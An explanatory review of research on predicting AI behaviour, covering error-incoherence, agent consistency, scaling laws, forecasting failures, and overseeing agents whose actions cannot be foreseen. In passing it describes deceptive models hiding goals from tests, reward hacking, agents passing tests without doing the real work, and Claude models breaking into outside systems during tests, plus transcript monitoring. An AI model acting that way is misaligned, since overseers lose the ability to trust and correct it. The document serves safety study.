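| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |

In this example, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy. When accuracy improves from 60% to 90%, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the entropy of the model's answers halves. Someone who knows how often the model gives each answer can therefore predict it more accurately after it improves, even though a larger share of its error is random. A model with 10% accuracy is as predictable as one with 90% accuracy, although its error-incoherence is 0.1 rather than 0.9.

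For tasks that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the average chance that the model would succeed on a new attempt at the same task after a randomly chosen failure. It depends on how failures are spread over the tasks as well as on how many there are. Suppose two models both score 60% on 100 questions. The first always answers the same 60 correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 40, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and makes only one kind of mistake on each, so its error-incoherence is 0.6. If each question had four options and the second model spread its errors evenly over the three wrong ones, its error-incoherence would be 0.73.

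### The models and the tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. The models were among the leading ones in the summer of 2025, but much stronger ones have come out since.

Two of the tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. For each question in these tests, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, which a predictor who can read the prompt would know about.

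The main results for multiple-choice questions use surprisal in place of squared error. The leading models gave a probability for every option. Let *f* be the probabilities from one attempt, *f̄* a type of average over attempts, and *y* a forecast that puts 100% on the right answer. The model's average surprisal at the right answer is then

$$E\left[\log\frac{1}{f(\text{right answer})}\right]=D(y\,\|\,\bar f)+E\left[D(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]$$

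The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues report that squared error gave similar results.

They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix reported problems in software projects. They recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, so two attempts with completely different code count as identical if they pass the same tests. The study therefore measures variance in the outcome of the agent's work, not in its individual commands.

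The last set of questions was about safety matters such as self-preservation. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, so reading one reply would have given almost no help in predicting the next. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

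The most consistent result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more reasoning on average. It also rose with the number of actions an agent took on SWE-bench. The trend appeared across all the models and types of task they tested.

Models write more when questions are harder, so difficulty could explain this. Two commenters on the LessWrong essay didn't find the result very surprising. One thought it was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect a model to pursue a wrong goal more often just because a task is hard.

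To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher among the longer ones. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

Even this comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors vary. On many questions, a short argument might be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model was answering. A predictor can still use the length of a run, because if an agent has taken many more steps than it usually needs for a task, its mistakes in that run are probably less like its mistakes in other runs.

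Developers can also let a model reason for longer by raising its reasoning budget. Doing so improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the model more chances to backtrack and correct itself.

Combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence much more. Hägele and colleagues sampled o4-mini's answer to each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same. For the 60% model in the example above, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't use this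 method as easily, because it would have to undo each attempt before making the next.

### What happens as models grow

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how much the largest Qwen3 model wrote about them, and then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose, but the rise was noisy.

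Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate whatever the difficulty, while variance fell more slowly on harder questions. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the error even as the total error fell. A larger model could therefore have higher error-incoherence than a smaller one and still make fewer random mistakes.

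Two other model families gave broadly similar results. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Meta's Llama 3 was the exception on MMLU, where its error-incoherence didn't rise even on the hardest questions.

The clearest increase in error-incoherence with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function by taking many small steps downhill. They then started each model from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal faster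 than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

The variance in the final positions in this experiment came from the different starting points, not from random sampling. The software always chose the most probable token, so a model would take exactly the same path again from the same start. Error-incoherence can therefore be high even when H(q), the agent's own randomness, is zero.

### What the critics objected to

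The LessWrong essay's strongest objection is to the word "incoherence", which readers will naturally take to mean confused or self-defeating behavior. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model would count as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, but the error is so small that it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

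Another commenter notes that random behavior is sometimes the best strategy, as in matching pennies. Ideal play there would score as highly incoherent on a measure that counted all variation as error. The commenter also wants variety from a model for creative writing. Error-incoherence is therefore meaningful only when there is one correct target, which is why Hägele and colleagues limited their main measurements to tasks with known answers.

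The essay's author also thinks the paper emphasizes the wrong results, because in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. A commenter replied that several comparisons between models showed no clear direction, and the author then edited the essay. The author also argues that small models missed the lowest point in the artificial task because they weren't able to reach it, so their bias isn't evidence of a wrong goal. The commenter thinks the experiment is at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it.

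That commenter gives a more general reason why the measure might matter for goal-level prediction. A very capable model with a wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent way, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. If its errors are mostly random, it is less likely to be pursuing a stable wrong goal. Still, the commenter calls the paper's results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

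A model that hides its goal is a difficult case for this argument. One of the researchers replied to the critics that this would count as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. But the measurements would show this bias only if the model pursued its goal during the tests, and the essay's author points out that a deceptive model might instead look friendly and make only random errors.

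### What the researchers changed and kept

In the discussion under the essay, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That term doesn't cover how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence.

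In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its "error-incoherence", the term used in the revised paper. They replaced the original post's heading, "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", with the narrower claim that larger models' errors won't necessarily be more coherent.

They still maintain that errors on long tasks come mostly from variance, and call this their most robust finding. They also still see the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. One of the researchers argued that trends in measured errors are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. But that argument assumes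 the trends continue far beyond the range of the experiments, and the trend with model size isn't consistent even within that range.

Hägele and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't cover one important source of consistent error. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, however, this part could become the main source of error as the model gets better at earning the reward. For example, training made the boat-racing agent more consistent in its mistake of crashing round in circles for points. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

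### Running the same agent again

Error-incoherence describes only an agent's errors, but someone predicting the agent usually wants to know how much all its runs vary. The simplest forecast is that a run will go like an earlier run of the same task. Several studies in 2026 measured how closely agents' runs match, which shows how accurate this forecast would be.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers turned off random sampling where possible. Runs still differed because of effects that an outside predictor can't observe, such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the company's servers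 are.

The researchers scored how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task by

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues also compared how often agents used each type of action, and in what order.

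The scores for all 15 agents are in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaging them by accuracy gives this pattern:

| Agents | Same outcome | Same mix of actions | Same order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate (71–80%) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Seven in between (44–67%) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Three least accurate (17–28%) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The most accurate agents had the most repeatable outcomes, and agents with success rates near 50% had the least repeatable. The order of actions was about as repeatable for strong agents as for weak ones. In this small sample, greater capability made an agent's results easier to predict from earlier runs, but not its sequence of actions.

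An agent's chance of success varies by task. If it were the same for every task, an agent with 50% accuracy would score only about 0.20 for outcomes over five runs. The agent in the tracker with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55, so much of its success and failure depends on the task rather than chance.

Rabanser and colleagues, however, describe outcome consistency as low for all the models. Princeton's researchers report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although they were more accurate. Reliability in that comparison also covers how well agents judge their chances of success and cope with rephrased instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task to choose from.

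Greater capability could make an agent's actions less predictable without making its results worse, because a stronger agent may know more ways to do a task. A weak coding agent might know only one way to find a bug, while a strong one might read the code in one run and write a small experiment in the next. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the models differ in more than size. It also covers only one agent program for each set of tasks, and only 26 customer-service tasks.

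### Which details vary

Yagubyan (2026) looked more closely at the actions in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six models carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. Sampling was on, as it usually is when companies deploy agents. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation started with the models.

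Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. For example, "search, read, edit, test" and "search, edit, test" differ by one deletion out of four steps, which gives a similarity of 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87. The inputs agents gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly. How predictable an agent seems therefore depends on how precisely the predictor describes its actions.

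How much the details varied had no clear relationship with success. However, models that used the same tools in nearly the same order every time completed 90.2% of those tasks correctly, compared with 61.2% when the order varied more. An observer who forecasts only which tools an agent will use can therefore ignore most of the unpredictable behavior and still capture the part related to success.

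Vague requests made agents less consistent. With requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", similarity fell to 0.52 for the details and 0.79 for the tool order. Model size made little visible difference within families. For tool order, GPT-4.1 scored 0.91 and its smaller version 0.92, while GPT-4o scored 0.87 and its smaller version 0.90. These gaps are well within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B was clearly less consistent than the other models, at 0.71.

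When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps about 60% of the time. A predictor who waits to see those steps can therefore rule out many of the agent's possible paths.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), the most accurate of four models was also the most consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences per task, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On tasks where a model used at most two sequences, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time.

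Much of that difference came from easy questions, on which models were both consistent and right. On the 36 hardest questions, models acted consistently in 61 cases, and their answers were wrong in 52 of them. An observer who had watched earlier runs could have predicted the model's next actions quite well in those 61 cases, but would have been wrong 85% of the time if they had taken consistency as a sign of a correct answer.

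## Forecasting what a model can do and where it will fail

Before training a model, developers use smaller ones to forecast whether it will be worth the cost. These forecasts work well for average performance but much less well for particular abilities.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. The loss is the model's average surprisal per token, so a model with a lower loss predicts text better. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range.

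*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic formula:

$$L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computing, model size or amount of data. Researchers estimate the other three numbers from experiments. *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, because several words could often come next in a text. This floor corresponds to H(q) in the surprisal formula, and the shrinking term corresponds to D(q‖p), the model's own forecasting error.

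The exponent α is usually small, so large increases in computing reduce the loss only modestly. If α is 0.08, for example, doubling the computing removes about 5% of the loss above the floor. Removing half of it takes about 5,800 times as much computing.

To forecast a large model's loss, developers train a series of small ones, fit a formula called a scaling law to their results and extend the curve. Before training each model, they have to choose settings such as how much each training step can change the weights, and a reliable forecast can require trying many combinations of these settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations for each size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible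 but predicted the larger models' loss poorly, and with 256 its predictions were accurate.

Mistakes in these forecasts can lead developers to train models poorly. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model's size should grow much faster than its training data, but a 2022 study concluded that both should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, early language models had too little training because of the first conclusion.

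### What the loss leaves out

Developers can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed this with GPT-3 and Gopher. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion weights, but 60% at 280 billion.

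Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model's average surprisal on those tokens falls from 10 bits to 0. The model has learned to add perfectly, but its loss has fallen by only 0.00001 bits per token.

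Even the developers of a finished model may not know about an ability until someone gives the model the right input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models suddenly did much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast of what a model can do therefore also has to account for how people will use the model.

The loss is still a useful guide when there is a similar model for comparison. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer who has tested one model can therefore predict the abilities of another trained on the same data to the same loss. But this doesn't help with a model that reaches a lower loss than any before it.

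### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix.

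Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument that a model's underlying skill can improve steadily for a long time before its score changes if the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates this with a score of the form *xⁿ*, which stays near zero for most values of *x* and then climbs steeply.

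Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has the same chance *x* of getting each one right, and it needs all ten. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is *x*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
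| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

As a model improves at a task with many steps, the average number of steps it gets right rises steadily, but its chance of completing the whole task barely moves at first. On a test with 100 ten-step tasks, a model that gets each step right half the time has a 91% chance of completing none of them. Researchers who look only at completed tasks would then see no sign of the skill it already has.

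A forecaster who measures the separate steps could predict the jump, but small errors in the per-step estimates matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 13% of the time. In this case, an error of one percentage point in the per-step forecast changes the forecast for the whole task by a factor of almost three. The jump matters in practice even if the underlying skill grew steadily, because a coding agent that gets nine of ten necessary changes right may still leave the test failing.

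Scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump. The survey lists four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which scores rose sharply even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at different stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. It measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, which can show gradual progress, but this probability started to improve only when the loss fell below a certain threshold. Schaeffer and his co-authors had themselves accepted that some real jumps might exist. Trends can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* found tasks on which models got worse as they grew and then better again, or the other way round.

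According to the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In October, Lourie and colleagues wrote that well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity, but not all. They cite an earlier study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

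Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by predicting an average over many tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' results to estimate how long each task would take a person. The best models released in 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about one to two and a half hours, and this length had doubled roughly every six months. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be shorter than about an hour. Forecasters can use a trend like this to predict what share of two-hour tasks next year's models will complete, but not whether they will complete a particular one.

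### Do models fail where people expect?

Most users have no test data and judge whether a model can do a task by how hard the task looks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) examined how well this works for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, a family from an open research project. Some had only learned to predict text, while others had further training to follow instructions.

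The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues first asked people how hard they found sample questions. They then looked for features that matched these judgments, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used them to give each question a difficulty from 0 to 100. The difficulty is an estimate, based on the participants' opinions, of the percentage of people who would fail the question. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model refused or responded without answering.

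Models did worse on questions that people considered harder, so human judgments of difficulty help predict failure. But models also got easy questions wrong, and no LLaMA model answered even 60% of the easiest ones correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Easy science questions were an exception, and GPT-4 answered almost all of them correctly.

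The later models also avoided fewer questions. Raw models often failed by producing text that plainly didn't answer the question, while models trained to follow instructions tended to give plausible wrong answers. In a second experiment, people judged whether models' answers were correct, and they reliably caught wrong answers only for easy sums and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple. Users who miss a model's mistakes can't use them to predict where it will fail next.

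"Reliable" in the study's title refers to whether errors follow a pattern people can understand. The later models were right more often overall, which can make individual failures more surprising even as forecasts improve on average. If a user knows that an old model answers half of the easy questions correctly and a new one answers 95%, the surprisal of a failure rises from 1 bit to 4.3 bits.

Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or write out long reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen.

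For newer models, how hard people find a question is also a poor guide to whether the model will fail on it. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human attempts at each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, an open-weight model, solved 47% of the puzzles that people got right all three times and 18% of those they always got wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people always got wrong, and the researchers couldn't find a single reason for its success.

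People also generalize from one answer to another. Participants in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) explained their expectations with remarks like "This question is just math, it should know". This reasoning works less well for models than it might for people. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely even between tasks based on the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject didn't explain the differences.

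### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A predictor with test results can do better by describing a task in more detail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, replaced a single level of difficulty with 18 scales. Their method, called ADeLe, has three main steps:

1. GPT-4o rates how much each question demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and how unusual the question is.
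2. A language model answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. A statistical model learns to predict that language model's success from a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

The profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its reasoning abilities were between levels 4 and 5. Typical questions on the first test required at most level 2, while those on the second reached level 4 or 5.

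Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 language models and 16,108 questions. They used concordance to measure how well its forecasts separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. A forecast based only on a model's average score would get 0.5, the same as guessing. ADeLe averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. On familiar tasks, its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average.

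The 2025 preprint of the study gives the results for each model. These are four of OpenAI's, from weakest to strongest:

| Model | Questions right | Concordance, familiar tasks | Concordance, new tasks | Concordance, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

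In Meta's Llama family, concordance on familiar tasks rose with every increase in size, from 0.79 to 0.87. Among OpenAI's models, forecasts improved up to GPT-4o and then got worse for o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think o1 scored lower because the test had too few questions hard enough for it. The test also had too few very easy questions for Babbage-002. The comparison between models therefore partly reflects the choice of questions.

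Concordance also ignores how often a model succeeds overall. A forecast that Babbage-002 will fail every question is right 90% of the time, and a forecast that GPT-4o will always succeed is right 71% of the time. Microsoft's article about the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably GPT-4o's concordance of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of forecasts that came true.

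*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies similar methods to agents, predicting whether coding agents will complete particular tasks. The project's files, its tests and a correct solution all improved predictions of a task's difficulty over using the problem description alone. A user who asks an agent to fix a new bug has the files but no correct solution, so their forecast would be less accurate.

### Can models predict their own failures?

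A forecaster could also ask the model itself instead of collecting test results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were better at making this distinction, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT models.

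Models' ratings of task difficulty can be especially misleading for tasks they rate as easy. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and separately rated how hard each task was. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks but otherwise had little to do with how often they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail to a task lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell most on tasks the models had rated easy. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments, found that human experts' difficulty ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

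### Are newer models' failures easier to foresee?

Ordinary users probably find the failures of newer models harder to foresee. The oldest models failed so often that users could expect failure. Newer models fail less, but they still get some easy questions wrong, and they often get hard questions right that people would expect them to fail. The evidence about users' own judgments comes mainly from models released by 2023, so the size of this effect in the strongest current models is uncertain.

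A predictor with detailed test results was better at identifying GPT-4o's failures than those of much older models. This advantage nearly disappeared for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the predictor's concordance was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for Babbage-002. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models forecast other models' results. The forecasting models quickly learned which tasks older models tended to fail. For current models, their forecasts were very accurate on questions those models almost always got right but mediocre on harder ones, although the study included few harder questions.

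As models improve, predictors also have fewer failures to learn from. On ADeLe's 16,108 questions, o1 made about 2,500 mistakes, while a model that got 99% right would make about 160. Those 160 mistakes, spread over 18 kinds of demand, would give a predictor little evidence about where the model will fail next, unless researchers keep adding questions that the model still gets wrong.

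## Overseeing an agent whose actions cannot be foreseen

Suppose someone at a company must decide whether to let a coding agent work on the company's software overnight. If the agent is a better programmer than anyone on the staff, nobody can list in advance the commands it will run. The person who decides what the agent may do is its overseer. An overseer can also be another program, or an AI system that approves a more capable version of itself. In each case, the overseer needs grounds for approval other than a forecast of the agent's exact actions.

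### Approving a successor

Theorists have studied this problem mainly for agents that design other agents. By Vinge's principle, an AI system that designs a more capable successor can't predict exactly what the successor will do. The designer needs what Arbital calls Vingean reflection, which means predicting the consequences of running an agent without knowing its exact future actions. The problem also arises whenever an agent decides whether to think for another minute, because it doesn't yet know what it will conclude.

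The designer can replace a list of actions with a general statement:

$$\forall b:\ (\text{the successor does } b)\rightarrow(b \text{ is safe})$$

The quantifier ∀*b* means "for every action *b*". According to Arbital, the successor's actions, observations and internal states should appear only inside quantifiers in the formal theory. The designer can know that a quantified statement is true without knowing any particular action. Similarly, someone who knows that a program doubles any whole number it receives can be sure the output will be even without knowing the input.

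Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, argue that the usual model of a rational agent doesn't fit an agent building a successor smarter than itself. In that model, an agent works out the consequences of each plan and picks the one with the best expected result. If a plan includes building a successor, the agent would have to work out everything the successor will do, which it could do only if it were as smart as the successor. They therefore review agents that rely on formal proofs about their successors. They think real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but consider proof-based agents the best formal model available.

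### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ask whether such an agent could approve a successor much like itself. They call agents that can do this "tiling agents" because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A acts only after proving that an action is safe. Its proofs use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic. A designs a faster agent, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. B meets A's own standard, so A should apparently approve it. But A's attempt to prove that B is safe fails:

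1. B does an action *b* only if it has found a proof in T that *b* is safe.
2. A can therefore prove that if B does *b*, then T proves that *b* is safe.
3. To approve B, A has to prove that if B does *b*, then *b* is safe.
4. Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires the principle that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
5. A reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory can't do this in general.

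Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a theory T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. T can therefore prove that its proofs of P are trustworthy only if it can already prove P. Such a guarantee doesn't help A trust a successor, B, whose actions A can't list, because A would need a separate safety proof for every action B might justify.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." Logicians can construct such sentences within arithmetic. Assume that T proves □P → P. The argument then goes as follows:

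1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is a simple calculation.
2. L states that P follows if T proves L. Combining these facts gives a proof of P, so T can show that □L → □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P. T can therefore show that □L → P.
4. But □L → P is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and step 3 then gives P.

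This argument works for any statement P. If T could prove □P → P for every P, that would include the case where P is "0 = 1", and T would then prove that 0 = 1.

The difficulty is that A has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. A knows exactly which rule B follows, so it has no reason to doubt B's motives or skill. If B shows A a particular proof, A can check it line by line and reach the same conclusion without any general principle of trust.

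### Partial solutions

An agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that T's proofs are trustworthy. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can't approve another that reasons in T. Adding ten such layers allows ten generations of successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid this decline, but conclude that the methods only partly solve the underlying problem.

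An agent that trusts its successors too easily can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or make sure that a later successor does, so it leaves the job to its successor. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this problem, called the procrastination paradox, alongside the Löbian obstacle. A satisfactory theory has to let an agent trust a sound successor enough to approve it, without allowing endless delay.

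Agents that reason with probabilities may not need such proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to these agents, though he didn't show that they would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues had earlier proved that their logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, comes to trust its own future probabilities.

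Even when each successor warrants high confidence, a long line of them warrants less, because the small risks add up over many generations, as small error rates do over the steps of a long task.

### Checking an action

An overseer who can't predict an action may still be able to check it before it takes effect. For example, anyone with a computer can check two proposed prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, even though hardly anyone could find those factors quickly. Similarly, a manager who has no idea how to fix a bug can still run the tests on a coding agent's fix.

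In chess, judging a grandmaster's moves must be about as hard as finding them. A typical position has perhaps 30 legal moves, so an amateur who could reliably judge whether any given move was best could go through all 30 and play perfectly. By contrast, a large number has far too many possible factors to try, so being able to check its factors doesn't let anyone find them. An amateur can still check simpler facts about a chess move, such as whether it is legal or gives checkmate, but can't tell whether a queen sacrifice will lead to an advantage 20 moves later.

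Actions outside chess can also have obscure consequences. A command to delete a file is short and easy to read, but the overseer may not know whether another program will need that file next month. Tests help only if they measure what the overseer cares about. Running them won't catch an agent that has found a way to pass them without doing what the overseer wants.

Checking every action also takes time, so overseers often use other programs to review records afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others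 as serious. If Claude's review had raised a false alarm for one in 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find the four incidents.

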